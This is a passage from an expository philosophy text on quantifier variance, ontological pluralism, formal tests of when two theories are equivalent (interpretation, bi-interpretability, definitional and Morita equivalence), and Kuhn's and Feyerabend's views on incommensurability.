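Suppose that "There is an F" expresses the proposition N(F) when the nihilist says it and U(F) when the universalist says it, and that both quantifiers obey both rules.

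1. F entails being such that N(F), by Introduction for the nihilist's quantifier.
2. So U(F) entails N(F), by Elimination for the universalist's quantifier, taking p to be N(F).

The same reasoning with the quantifiers swapped shows that N(F) entails U(F). So if "There are chairs" is true when the universalist says it, it is also true when the nihilist says it.

The argument works only if "entails" means the same thing whoever is speaking. Dorr therefore suggests definitions that do not mention objects. On one of them, F entails G if being F is the same as being both F and G. If we instead said that F entails G when, necessarily, everything that is F is also G, the two rules would change with the language, because the nihilist and the universalist mean different things by "everything" and so would mean different things by "entails".

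Sider (2023), in *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance*, replies on Hirsch's behalf that the smaller quantifier does not obey Introduction. His example is a language whose speakers believe only in simples and living things, but the reply works equally well for the nihilist. The universalist thinks there are chairs and that N(chair), the proposition nihilists express with "There are chairs", is false. So the universalist will conclude that being a chair does not entail being such that N(chair). Since "entails" is now supposed to mean the same in every language, the nihilist must agree. The nihilist can even explain why: some simples are arranged chairwise although N(chair) is false.

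Nihilists can still be said to use "there is" as a quantifier, because they never go wrong when they infer "There is an F" from a true sentence of the form "a is F". They have no true sentences of the form "a is a chair". Sider argues that everyday habits of reasoning require only this, since they concern whole sentences rather than entailments between properties. If a critic insists that a real quantifier must obey Dorr's rules, Hirsch and Warren are willing to talk about "quantifier-like" expressions instead.

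However, the reply seems to give one language a special status. By Dorr's theorem, all quantifiers that obey both rules are equivalent, and Sider thinks that the largest possible quantifier obeys them. It covers even more than the universalist's, because it also includes temporal parts, such as the part of a chair that exists only on Tuesday. Sider doesn't think this makes it the best, because a quantifier can cover the most without being the right one for asking what really exists. He does believe that one quantifier meaning is privileged, but not because it covers the most, and he is inclined to think that only simples exist in the privileged sense.

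Sider's reply suits disputes about parts and wholes, in which everyone can describe the same simples, better than it suits Carnap's example of numbers. Suppose one group of mathematicians introduces numbers, and another introduces directions by stipulating that two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel. If both groups' predicates expressed properties from a common stock, there should be a fact about whether being a number rules out being a direction, even if neither group has stipulated an answer. It seems misguided to expect such a fact if mathematicians can introduce new objects freely. Sider suggests that a variantist about numbers could say instead that each language has its own properties. We could not then state Dorr's argument, because we could not apply one group's quantifier to the other group's properties.

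### Can the nihilist explain the universalist's language?

Eklund and John Hawthorne have raised another problem, which draws on the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. In a Tarskian theory, "Fido barks" is true because "Fido" refers to something and that thing barks. Suppose the universalist names a table "a" and says "a is a table". A nihilist who believes in variance wants to say that this sentence is true in U. On the Tarskian theory, "a" must then refer to something that "is a table" applies to, but the nihilist thinks there are no tables. If nihilists can't say what "a" refers to, it seems that they can't admit that U is a possible language.

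Hirsch and Warren first reply that nihilists can give a Tarskian theory of U if they use enough set theory. In a simplified version of the construction, "a+b" refers to the set whose members are the simples a and b, and "is partly red" applies to any set with a red member. In the three-simples world there are seven sets with at least one simple as a member, so "There are seven objects" comes out true.

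Eklund objects that nihilists who interpret U in this way are treating the universalist as talking about sets, which the nihilists already believe in. They make sense of U only by denying that its ontology is bigger than their own.

Hirsch and Warren also answer more directly that if "exists" varies in meaning between the languages, "refers" should vary with it. Universalists can truly say in U that "table" refers to tables. Nihilists need not be able to say the same thing in N, and need to know only the circumstances in which each sentence of U is true. Sud and Manley similarly point out that nihilists could accept Tarski's principle for their own language without requiring it to hold for every other. Nihilists already paraphrase "There is a cup" as "There are simples arranged cupwise", so they seem to understand U well enough. Dorr has suggested a more general method of translating each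 sentence S of U as "If universalism were true, S would be true."

Eklund nevertheless draws a useful distinction from both arguments. The first claim is that the nihilist and the universalist could each speak a language in which their claims are true. The second is that "there is" has the meaning of an unrestricted quantifier in both languages. If the nihilist translates the universalist's "There is a cup" as a claim about many simples, the first claim may be true, but the translation doesn't support the second. The collapse and Tarskian arguments mainly threaten the second claim.

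Pluralists about frameworks don't need "exists" to have several equally good meanings. Eklund now leans towards the view that a language with our concept of existence is just one of many equally good languages, whether or not the others have quantifiers. If we can describe the world equally well without saying what exists, questions about existence lose much of their special importance. This form of pluralism is more promising than one that depends on what counts as a quantifier, but its defenders still have to show that the languages are equally good.

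### Two quantifiers in one language

Pluralists about ways of being think, for example, that abstract things such as numbers exist in a different way from concrete things such as cups. They need two quantifiers for a different purpose, to express these different ways of existing. Quine linked existence to "there is", which made their view hard to understand, since "there is" seems to mean the same thing in "There is a prime number" and "There is a cup". Kris McDaniel and Jason Turner revived the view by proposing two quantifiers, ∃ₐ for abstract things and ∃꜀ for concrete ones. Turner compares reality to separate pegboards, with abstract things on one and concrete things on another.

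Anyone can define two such quantifiers, just as we can use "There is nothing in the fridge" to talk only about food. McDaniel and Turner also claim that the language that best reflects the structure of reality contains both quantifiers and defines neither. They therefore think, unlike Hirsch, that there is a best language, so their view does not support the idea that rival frameworks are equally good.

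They also can't answer the collapse argument in Warren's way. Their two quantifiers belong to the same language, so if both obey the standard rules, Harris's result applies and the quantifiers are equivalent. Turner changes the rules. If someone tells you that a book is about Tony, but not whether Tony is a person or a number, you can't infer either "∃꜀x (the book is about x)" or "∃ₐx (the book is about x)" until you know in which way Tony exists. So he lets us infer "∃꜀x (x is F)" from "t is F" only if we add the premise "∃꜀x (x = t)", and he treats ∃ₐ in the same way. The step from line 2 to line 3 of the collapse argument then fails, because a thing that exists in one way may not exist in the other.

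This looks less like a trick given that everyday restricted quantifiers need the same rule. If we are talking only about food, we can't infer "There is something in the fridge" from "Elly the electron is in the fridge". Eklund points out that the solution suits variantists less well, because they think that the nihilist's and the universalist's quantifiers are both unrestricted.

Pluralists about ways of being must also explain what they mean by "some things" when they say that some things exist in different ways. Trenton Merricks argues that if this general quantifier is just shorthand for "some abstract or concrete things", pluralists can't express their disagreement with someone who believes in a third way of being. If it isn't shorthand, it seems to stand for a way of being that everything shares, and the original motivation for separating abstract from concrete existence disappears.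 Turner replies that pluralists can instead analyse existing in general as existing in one of the two ways. Others can dispute this analysis, just as people dispute the claim that to act rightly is to maximise happiness.

Some also suspect that pluralism is just monism, the view that there is only one way of being, in new notation. A monist can replace the pluralist's two quantifiers, one for abstract things and one for concrete things, with a single quantifier and the predicates "is abstract" and "is concrete". Turner (2010), in *Logic and Ontological Pluralism*, answers that this translation does not preserve logical truth. The monist's sentence "Everything is either abstract or concrete" is not a truth of logic. Its pluralist translation is "Everything that exists abstractly exists either abstractly or concretely, and so does everything that exists concretely", which is a truth of logic.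 Monists could make their sentence a truth of logic too, by defining "abstract" as "not concrete". But then "Nothing is both abstract and concrete" also becomes a truth of logic for them, whereas pluralists can allow the two ways of being to overlap. Turner later conceded that this argument depends on which words we count as logical, and that he didn't know how to justify his choice.

Even if the two views differ, the monist's may be simpler, although it has more basic expressions (one quantifier and two predicates, against the pluralist's two quantifiers). Turner admits that a quantifier arguably adds more complexity than a predicate, because a quantifier supplies a whole realm of things, which predicates only divide up. He thinks this counts somewhat against pluralism without refuting it.

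## Formal tests of whether two theories say the same thing

Critics suspect that Turner's theory of two ways of being is monism in new notation, and one might also suspect that the nihilist and the universalist differ only in notation. Logicians have several tests that bear on such suspicions. In logic, a *theory* is a set of sentences in a formal language, and a *model* of it is any structure in which all of those sentences are true. For example, the nihilist's theory of the three-simples world might consist of the single sentence "There are exactly three things". Any structure containing exactly three things is a model of it.

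### One theory inside another

The weakest test is whether one theory has an *interpretation* in the other. *Bi-interpretation in Weak Set Theories* (Freire and Hamkins 2020) uses fractions as an example. Using only integers, we can let the pair (1, 2) stand for a half. The pair (2, 4) also stands for a half, so we count (p, q) and (r, s) as the same fraction if p × s = q × r. Once we define addition and multiplication for pairs, every truth about fractions becomes a truth about pairs of integers.

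In general, to interpret theory A in theory B, we need three things:

- a formula of B that picks out which objects of B, or which lists of them of some fixed length, stand for A's objects
- a rule for when two lists stand for the same object
- a definition in B's language of each of A's predicates.

If an interpretation of theory A in theory B treats A's objects as lists, it translates "There is an object such that…" as "There is a list such that…". The interpretation succeeds if B proves the translation of every theorem of A.

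Interpretation therefore preserves theorems. It also ensures that if B is consistent, so is A, because a contradiction in A would translate into one in B. But it need not preserve much else. For example, B may prove the translation of a sentence that A neither proves nor disproves.

Interpretation is the test that corresponds to reduction, and like reduction it may be possible in only one direction. We can interpret the complex numbers as pairs of real numbers, but Freire and Hamkins note that we can't interpret the real numbers in the complex numbers using only addition and multiplication. An interpretation only requires definitions that turn the theorems of one theory into theorems of the other, while a reduction also requires those definitions to be correct.

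Two theories are *mutually interpretable* if each has an interpretation in the other. Set theory provides clear examples of mutually interpretable theories that do not say the same thing. The standard axioms for sets, known as ZF, do not settle the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is bigger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Adding this hypothesis to ZF gives one theory, and adding its denial gives another. The two theories are mutually interpretable, but they disagree about whether such a set exists.

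Someone who denies the continuum hypothesis can make sense of a believer by restricting attention to the constructible sets, which are roughly those that we can build up in stages using explicit definitions. The hypothesis is true of these sets, whatever other sets exist. The believer can make sense of the denier by using forcing, a technique for building universes of sets with chosen properties, and Freire and Hamkins explain how to build a suitable one inside the believer's own universe. So each can interpret the other's theorems in a way that makes them all true. But they still disagree about whether the hypothesis is true of all the sets there are.

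Neither side can recover its original universe of sets by translating into the other's theory and back. If the denier moves to the constructible sets and then builds a universe inside them where the hypothesis fails, it need not resemble the one she started with, because she discarded all her other sets in the first step. The same problem arises with the axiom of choice, which says that given any collection of non-empty sets, we can form a set by choosing one member from each. Those who accept the axiom and those who reject it can interpret each other's theories, but they can't recover their original universes either.

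Mutual interpretations are therefore weaker than the translations in the dilemma about translation, because they preserve theorems and not truth conditions.

### Coming back to the start

Stricter tests require a successful round trip between the theories. We start with any model of A, define a model of B inside it, and then define a model of A inside that model of B. The theories are *bi-interpretable* if the result is always a perfect copy of the original, if A can define which original object goes with which copy, and if the same holds when we start from B. Each sentence of A is then provably equivalent to its translation into B and back.

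Bi-interpretability preserves much more than theorems. Friedman and Visser (2025) explain in *When Bi-interpretability Implies Synonymy* that it preserves the symmetries of each model (the ways of rearranging its objects without changing any relations between them) and whether a theory has a finite list of axioms. It does not preserve the number of objects in a model.

Ali Enayat proved that no two different theories that include all of ZF are bi-interpretable, so the believer and the denier fail this test. The result depends on both theories including all of ZF. Freire and Hamkins show that different theories can be bi-interpretable without the axiom that every set has a set of all its subsets. They also show that every universe satisfying ZF is bi-interpretable with one in which replacement, one of ZF's axioms, fails. People who disagree about an axiom are therefore not always describing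 different structures.

*Definitional equivalence* is stricter still. We add to each theory definitions of the other theory's vocabulary and check whether the two enlarged theories have the same consequences. For example, one theory of ordering might use "<" and another "≤". The first can define x ≤ y as "x < y or x = y", and the second can define x < y as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y". Translating into the other theory and back returns the same objects, not just copies of them, so definitional equivalence preserves the number of objects. Friedman and Visser point out that even definitionally equivalent theories can differ in whether they have a model that a computer could work out.

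Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, think that definitional equivalence is too strict. We can base Euclidean geometry on points alone or on lines alone, and both versions seem to be the same geometry. But they are not definitionally equivalent, because the test lets us define new predicates and not new sorts of thing. *Morita equivalence* removes this restriction. From sorts that a theory already has, we may define a new sort that consists of:

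- ordered pairs of old things
- the things from two sorts, pooled together
- just those old things that satisfy some formula
- old things with some of them treated as one, as with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4).

Two theories are Morita equivalent if we can extend both by such definitions, in several steps if necessary, until they have the same consequences.

Most of these tests can be ordered by strength. Definitional equivalence implies bi-interpretability, which implies mutual interpretability, which implies interpretability in each direction. Definitional equivalence also implies Morita equivalence, but Morita equivalence is harder to compare with bi-interpretability because the two use similar tools. According to Meadows in *Beyond Linguistic Interpretation in Theory Comparison*, new sorts can almost always serve the same purpose as lists of objects in an interpretation.

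### Making seven objects out of three

The universalist can easily interpret the nihilist's theory by taking "thing" to mean "simple". Interpreting the universalist's theory is harder for the nihilist, who needs seven objects but has only a, b and c.

She can use ordered triples with repetition allowed, such as (a, a, b), which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 triples. She then treats triples with the same members as one object, regardless of order or repetition, so (a, a, b) and (b, a, b) are the same object.

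| Distinct members | Triples | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 18 | 3 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 7 |

The three triples with one distinct member, (a, a, a), (b, b, b) and (c, c, c), stand for the simples. From a and b, we can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 triples, two of which have only one distinct member. The other six stand for a+b. The same is true of the other two pairs, so 18 triples stand for three objects. The six orderings of a, b and c all stand for a+b+c.

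The nihilist also needs a definition of "part". One object is part of another if every member of the first object's triple is a member of the second's. So a is part of a+b, because a, the only member of (a, a, a), is also a member of (a, a, b).

She can say all this without believing in triples or sets. "There is a triple such that…" is short for "There are x, y and z such that…", where x, y and z need not be different. To say that (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (y₁, y₂, y₃) have the same members, she says that each x is identical to one of the y's and each y to one of the x's. The universalist's sentence "Something has more than one simple part" becomes "There are x, y and z that are not all identical", which the nihilist already accepts. If she has the word "red", "Something is partly red" becomes "There are x, y and z, at least one of which is red".

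The round trips also succeed. If the nihilist builds the seven objects and then keeps only those without smaller parts, she gets (a, a, a), (b, b, b) and (c, c, c), which she can match with a, b and c. If the universalist keeps only the three simples from his seven objects and builds seven new objects from triples of them, he can match each original object with the triples whose members are its simple parts. This matching works only if his theory rules out two different objects with the same simple parts, as standard theories of parts and wholes do. The two theories are then bi-interpretable.

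The definition of "part" matters here. The nihilist's world has six symmetries, because we can rearrange a, b and c in six ways without changing anything the nihilist's theory describes. The universalist's world also has six, because any rearrangement of the simples determines where the sums go. But if someone says only that there are seven things, without mentioning parts, her world has 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 symmetries, so her theory is not bi-interpretable with either of the others, even though she and the universalist agree on the number of things.

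Halvorson reaches a similar result in a different way. His nihilist forms pairs, treats (a, b) and (b, a) as the same pair, and adds the resulting composites to the simples. He concludes that the two theories are Morita equivalent. They are not definitionally equivalent, since no relabelling can match three objects with seven.

Halvorson thinks Morita equivalence is the better test of whether theories say the same thing. Theories that are equivalent by this test can differ in their number of objects, so he denies that a theory must have a definite number. He doubts that we could fix the number by choosing the version of the theory with the most objects, because he suspects that there may be no such version. The universalist's theory is not the largest, since he can define more than seven objects by forming pairs of his seven. Even if there were a largest version, Halvorson sees no reason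 to prefer it to the equivalent versions with fewer objects.

I think the proof is more secure than this conclusion. Halvorson argues that the nihilist was already implicitly quantifying over composites. But the nihilist could reply that she has only found a long-winded way of talking about three things, and that the universalist's sentences are true only when she reads them that way. Anyone who thinks the number of things is a fact about the world will take the mismatch between three and seven as evidence that Morita equivalence counts too many theories as equivalent.

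A proof that two theories are equivalent does not always support Putnam. He used geometry with points and geometry with lines to argue for conceptual relativity. Barrett and Halvorson (2016), in *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity*, prove that the two are equivalent in a precise sense, but deny that this undermines metaphysical realism. A realist can treat the two geometries as two wordings of one description, as Marvan suggested for the nihilist and the universalist.

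### Do new sorts add anything?

Barrett and Halvorson defend Morita equivalence by arguing that a theory extended with new sorts "says no more" than the original. They support this with three theorems. First, every model of the original theory expands to a model of the extended theory in exactly one way, apart from relabelling. Second, the extended theory proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. Third, we can translate the new vocabulary back into the old once we specify how the new things are related to the old ones.

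McEldowney (2019), in *On Morita Equivalence and Interpretability*, objects to this argument and thinks its conclusion is false. One reason to doubt the conclusion comes from a theory on which exactly one thing exists. If we pool that thing's sort with itself, we get a new sort with two things in it. All three theorems still hold, but someone who believes in only one thing might deny that she had believed in two all along. Lists would not give her a second thing, because if a is the only object, then (a, a, a) is the only triple.

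McEldowney suggests how defenders of Morita equivalence could respond, but proves that this response makes their test a special case of bi-interpretability. He recommends basing equivalence on interpretation instead. Doing so would still not support the claim that the nihilist and the universalist have inequivalent theories, because the 27 triples provide a bi-interpretation without pooling.

### Bi-interpretability and definitional equivalence

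The number of objects can differ between equivalent theories if bi-interpretability is the right test, but not if definitional equivalence is. Two papers from 2025 help explain when the choice of test matters.

Friedman and Visser prove that two bi-interpretable theories are definitionally equivalent if both can code finite sequences of their own objects, as the usual theories of arithmetic and sets can, and if the interpretations use single objects rather than lists and never treat different objects as one. The main step adapts the classic theorem that if we can pair each member of a set A with a different member of a set B, and each member of B with a different member of A, then we can match the two sets exactly. Friedman and Visser also show that we can't drop the condition about treating different objects as one, by constructing two theories that are bi-interpretable but not definitionally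 equivalent, where only one of the two interpretations violates that condition.

*Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-interpretability Apart* (Chen and Meadows 2025) gives a simpler example. One theory's only claim is that there are infinitely many things. The other adds a name, "c", for one of them, but makes no further claims about it. To get from the second theory to the first, we drop the name. To get back, we need an extra object, which we can build from triples of existing objects. A triple (x, y, z) stands for x if y = z, and all the triples in which y ≠ z together stand for a single new object, c. This makes the theories bi-interpretable. But they are not definitionally equivalent, because that would require the first theory to single out one of its existing objects as c, and nothing in it distinguishes any of them from the rest.

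The same thing happens with two theories that mathematicians use, second-order arithmetic and countable set theory. The first is about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The second is about sets no bigger than the set of whole numbers, including sets of sets. In second-order arithmetic, we can represent such a set by a diagram of its members, their members and so on, coded as a set of numbers. But many diagrams represent the same set, so we have to treat those diagrams as one object. Logicians had long known that the two theories are bi-interpretable. In 2024, Enayat and Mateusz Łełyk proved that they are not definitionally equivalent, but their proof assumed that an inaccessible cardinal, an extremely large infinite number, exists. Chen and Meadows prove it without that assumption. One of their proofs needs only basic arithmetic and the assumption that one of the two theories is consistent.

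In all these examples, the two tests give different results because an interpretation treats several things as one. The nihilist's interpretation does this too, treating six different triples as a+b. Chen and Meadows say that for most mathematical purposes, bi-interpretability is compelling evidence that two theories are informally equivalent. This is reasonable if we want to know what mathematicians can prove or construct. It is less clearly reasonable if we want to know how many things there are, because that question includes whether several things are really one.

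### Two versions of mechanics

Physicists usually present their theories as collections of mathematical models rather than in formal languages of this kind. To compare such theories, philosophers have used *categorical equivalence*. A theory's category of models contains its models and the structure-preserving maps between them. Two theories are categorically equivalent if we can convert the models and maps of each into those of the other, and converting them back recovers the originals, apart from relabelling. In *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, Barrett adds that for physical theories the conversion must also preserve observable content.

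Barrett applies this test to two versions of classical mechanics. In Lagrangian mechanics, we describe the state of a system by its positions and velocities, and in Hamiltonian mechanics by its positions and momenta. Take a particle of mass m that moves along a line and has potential energy V(x) when it is at x. Its Lagrangian, the function that determines how it moves, is

L = ½mv² − V(x).

Its momentum is p = mv. If we write its total energy, ½mv² + V(x), in terms of momentum, we get the Hamiltonian:

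H = p²/2m + V(x).

We can recover the velocity by dividing the momentum by m. Both functions predict the same motion, and textbooks usually treat the two versions as one theory, though some philosophers disagree.

Barrett's verdict on whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are equivalent depends on which structure we think matters. They are equivalent if the maps between models have to preserve the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian exactly and both theories keep positions separate from velocities or momenta. Barrett considers only systems for which we can convert velocities smoothly into momenta and back, and he suspects that the theories are inequivalent for other systems.

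But physicists also use a more general version of Hamiltonian mechanics, in which the space of possible states need not divide into positions and momenta. Some of its models have no Lagrangian counterpart, so the usual conversion no longer makes the theories equivalent.

The conversion also fails if we require the maps to preserve only how states change over time. Suppose we double the Lagrangian of a free particle from ½mv² to mv². The particle moves as before, so the two Lagrangians count as the same by this standard. But the particle's momentum at a given velocity has doubled, which changes the Hamiltonian from p²/2m to p²/4m. At a given momentum, the particle now moves at half the speed, so the two Hamiltonians count as different.

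Whether two theories are equivalent therefore depends on which maps we choose, and mathematics alone doesn't tell us which to choose. In *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), Weatherall, who helped introduce the test into the philosophy of physics, doubts that the category alone captures a theory's structure. Barrett and Halvorson think the test is too lenient, and March's *On some examples from first-order logic as motivation for categorical equivalence* also starts from a case in which it seems too lenient. In *Found in Translation* (2025), Meadows explains why a positive result is hard to interpret. When two theories are definitionally equivalent, anything we say in one language has a counterpart in the other, but conversions between models need not come from any such translation. Meadows proposes asking whether the models are definable from each other in the language mathematicians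 use to describe them, which he takes to be the language of set theory.

### Does the same form mean the same content?

Teitel (2021) argues in *What Theoretical Equivalence Could Not Be* that none of these tests can show that two theories say the same thing about the world, because we can use any sentence or piece of mathematics to represent the world in almost any way. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether two theories say the same thing without considering how people interpret and use them.

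The tests can give the wrong answer even when the words have their usual meanings. Teitel uses an example from the philosopher Lawrence Sklar, in which one theory is "All lions have stripes" and the other is "All tigers have stripes". If we define "tiger" as "lion" in the first theory, and "lion" as "tiger" in the second, the two have the same consequences. They therefore pass even the test of definitional equivalence, but they obviously mean different things.

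Defenders can reply that they apply the tests only to theories with the same observable consequences, which these two theories don't have. Teitel answers with a different pair. Isaac Newton believed in absolute space, and so believed that the whole universe has some speed through it, although no experiment could reveal that speed. If Newton was right, "The universe's centre of mass is moving at 1 metre per second" and "The universe's centre of mass is moving at 2 metres per second" say different things, even though they have the same logical form and the same observable consequences.

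Another reply is that we should test everything a community believes about lions and tigers, not single sentences. For example, if both theories also include "Nothing is both a lion and a tiger", we can no longer define one animal as the other. But as Teitel notes, the existing proofs don't cover such total theories, and it is doubtful that anyone could write one down.

Putnam required more than a formal match. The translation also has to preserve explanations, and both theories have to explain the same phenomena. This rules out the lions and tigers. But people who disagree about what exists may also disagree about what the phenomena are. Teitel mentions a version of quantum mechanics that physicists and philosophers combine with two different pictures of the world. In one, matter consists of brief flashes at points in space, and in the other it is spread out continuously. When someone reads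 a measuring device, believers in flashes think there is a short-lived pointer-shaped object, while the others think a field has high values throughout a pointer-shaped region. The mathematics is identical, so no formal test could distinguish the two pictures.

Teitel therefore argues that if defenders of the tests add a requirement strong enough to guarantee sameness of meaning by itself, the formal test is redundant. If they add a weaker requirement, they need an argument that it and the formal test are enough together, and he knows of no good argument for this.

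This seems right about what the tests can prove on their own, but they may still be useful alongside other evidence. The 27 triples provide a counterpart for every sentence in the universalist's theory, including complicated ones that nobody has considered. If we already have reason to think, as Hirsch does, that each sentence is true in the same circumstances as its counterpart, the construction shows that no sentence has been left out. But it gives van Inwagen no reason to think the circumstances are the same, because he thinks that "There are seven objects" is false of a world that contains only three simples, whereas its counterpart about triples is true.

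## Kuhn and Feyerabend on theories that cannot be translated

The nihilist and the universalist can find a counterpart for each of the other's sentences. In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, two philosophers of science at Berkeley, argued that supporters of rival scientific theories sometimes can't do even this. They called such theories *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common measure.

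The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. Take a square with sides one metre long. A 10-centimetre stick fits exactly ten times along a side, but it fits 14 times along the diagonal with about 1.4 centimetres left over. No stick, however short, fits a whole number of times into both. But we can still compare the two lines and see that the diagonal is longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn and Feyerabend both repeatedly said that we can compare incommensurable theories too, though many readers took them to mean the opposite.

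### Meanings and standards

As a physics student in the 1940s, Kuhn read Aristotle's physics and found much of it absurd. He later realised that he had misunderstood the word "motion". Aristotle used it for growth, decay and other kinds of change, as well as for movement from place to place. Once Kuhn stopped reading the modern meaning into it, the text made sense.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a scientific revolution changes the meanings of words along with scientists' problems, their standards and even what they see. For example, many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory of gravity because he did not explain how bodies attract each other. Once the theory was accepted, physicists stopped treating this as a scientific question, until Einstein answered it with general relativity. Kuhn used the term "incommensurability" for all these changes.

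Feyerabend used "incommensurable" more narrowly than Kuhn. He applied it to two theories whose main terms differ so much in meaning that we can't deduce either theory from the other, and no prediction of one can agree with or contradict a prediction of the other. He was attacking the idea that new theories reduce old ones.

Newton's and Einstein's theories of motion illustrate the point. For Newton, the momentum of a body of mass m and velocity v is mv. For Einstein, it is

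p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds, v²/c² is almost zero, so Einstein's formula gives almost exactly mv. It looks as though we have deduced Newton's law as a special case. Kuhn and Feyerabend denied this, because m still stands for mass as Einstein understood it, which can turn into energy, whereas Newton's mass can't. On their view, we have deduced a law that merely looks like Newton's. Kuhn accepted that the deduction explains why Newton's laws work so well.

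Philosophers now distinguish incommensurability of standards from incommensurability of meanings, and only the second could make theories untranslatable. Kuhn thought that all scientists want theories to be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful for further research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he also thought scientists can reasonably disagree about what these words require and which qualities matter most. Two astronomers could mean the same thing by "planet" and still disagree about whether to prefer a simple theory or a slightly more accurate one. They could also use "planet" in different senses while wanting the same things from a theory.

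### Kinds that may not overlap

In his later work, Kuhn tried to explain exactly why translation fails by looking at meanings. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) limits the claim to *kind terms*, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". His argument has four steps.

1. We learn kind terms in groups. Nobody fully understands "liquid" without being able to tell liquids from solids and gases, and physics students learn "force" together with "mass" and "weight".
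2. Kind terms carry expectations. If we call something a liquid, we expect it to pour.
3. Two kinds may not overlap unless one contains the other. All dogs are mammals, but no dog is a cat.
4. So if a rival theory sorts the same objects into kinds that cut across ours, we can't simply add its kinds to our own.

McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, quotes Kuhn's reason for the third step, the no-overlap principle. If an object belonged to two overlapping kinds, we would expect it to obey two incompatible laws. Kuhn mentions the duck-billed platypus as a creature that doesn't fit the existing kinds. People who discover such an animal have to redraw some of their categories rather than just add another label.

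Kuhn's best-known example is the word "planet". The ancient astronomer Ptolemy placed the earth at the centre of the universe and used the word for the bodies that wander against the fixed stars. Copernicus placed the sun at the centre and used the word for the bodies that travel around it.

| Body | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Planet | Planet |
| Sun | Planet | Not a planet |
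| Moon | Planet | Not a planet |
| Earth | Not a planet | Planet |

The Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds called "planet" share five members, but neither contains the other. Suppose a Copernican wants to translate Ptolemy's claim that planets travel around the earth. If she uses her own word "planet", which covers the earth, she makes Ptolemy say that the earth travels around itself. If she instead adds Ptolemy's kind to her vocabulary under a new name, Mars will belong to both kinds. She will then expect Mars to travel around the sun as a member of one kind and around the earth as a member of the other.

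But the Copernican could just talk about "the seven bodies that wander among the stars." This phrase picks out everything Ptolemy called a planet, and "Those seven bodies travel around the earth" seems to be true in the same circumstances as his sentence. Kuhn could reply that she has only described a collection, whereas Ptolemy thought its members belonged together by nature, so that discoveries about some of them would be a guide to the rest. The translation does lose this, but Hirsch requires only that a sentence and its translation be true in the same circumstances, so the Copernican may have succeeded by his standard. Kuhn's argument shows at most that she has no kind term that matches Ptolemy's.

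The no-overlap principle also seems too strong. "Predator" and "mammal" are both kind terms, and tigers are both, although sharks are not mammals and cows are not predators. Biologists use the two words together without trouble. The principle is more plausible for kinds meant as alternative answers to one question, such as what sort of heavenly body something is. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's planets are alternatives of this sort, so the objection does not undermine Kuhn's example.

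### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn borrowed an everyday example of failed translation from the linguist John Lyons. No French word covers exactly what "mat" covers in English. A French speaker who sees a cat on a mat might say it is on a *tapis*, a *paillasson* or a *carpette*, depending on the mat. Each may be correct on a particular occasion, but according to Kuhn no single French sentence is true in all and only the situations in which "The cat sat on the mat" is true.

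People can learn the languages of two theories even when neither can be fully translated into the other. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), Kuhn distinguished translating an old theory into modern language, which he thought was sometimes impossible, from interpreting it. A historian interprets Aristotle by learning to use his words as he did. Historians who do this become "bilinguals, not translators", and have to remember which vocabulary they are using. Feyerabend similarly thought one person could use concepts from two incommensurable theories, but not in the same argument.

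Kuhn must be right that understanding does not require translation, since children learn their first language without translating it. But Donald Davidson found it suspicious that Kuhn could explain supposedly untranslatable ideas so well in modern English.

Kuhn also thought that incommensurability affects only a few connected terms, which leaves scientists plenty to compare. Followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus can each predict where Mars will appear in the night sky and see whose prediction was closer, without agreeing about what a planet is.

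Feyerabend's version makes comparison harder because he thought the change in meaning spreads to every prediction. He claimed that even "The ball fell" means different things to an Aristotelian, who thinks the ball was moving towards its natural place, and a Newtonian, who thinks gravity pulled it. This seems exaggerated. The two disagree about why the ball fell, but they can agree that it was in someone's hand and is now on the floor.

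Even so, Feyerabend thought that an experiment could favour one incommensurable theory over another. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Scientists already knew about it, but it became evidence against the classical theory of heat only after Einstein predicted its random pattern using a rival theory that treats heat as the motion of molecules. The physicist Jean Perrin then confirmed the prediction. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should welcome incommensurable alternatives to their best theories, because they can recognise some evidence against a theory only by using a rival theory.

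The example shows why rivals are useful, but it is in tension with the claim that their predictions can't contradict each other. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, notes that the philosopher Dudley Shapere asked whether incommensurable theories would be rivals at all. Feyerabend answered that they disagree about what exists, so if one is true, the other is not. This makes them rivals, but it doesn't help pluralists, who want both frameworks to be legitimate.

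### The objection from reference

In the 1960s, Israel Scheffler pointed out that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Suppose one historian says that the author of *Macbeth* was born in Stratford, and another says that Anne Hathaway's husband was not. The two descriptions differ in meaning, but both refer to Shakespeare, so the historians can't both be right. In the same way, Newton and Einstein could contradict each other about mass if they were referring to the same quantity, even though we can't translate Newton's word.

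Saul Kripke and Putnam strengthened this objection with the *causal theory of reference*. On this theory, people can introduce a word such as "gold" by pointing to a sample and applying the word to everything of the same kind. Later speakers inherit the reference even if they have different beliefs about gold. Scientists with rival theories could therefore be referring to the same thing.

As McDowell shows, Kuhn thought this theory worked very well for individual bodies such as Mars, which astronomers could follow through the Copernican revolution, and fairly well for gold. But he denied that it worked for the kind *planet*, since the word came to cover different bodies. He also argued that for chemists in 1750, being liquid was essential to water, so "water" did not pick out the same things as "H₂O", which covers ice and steam as well.

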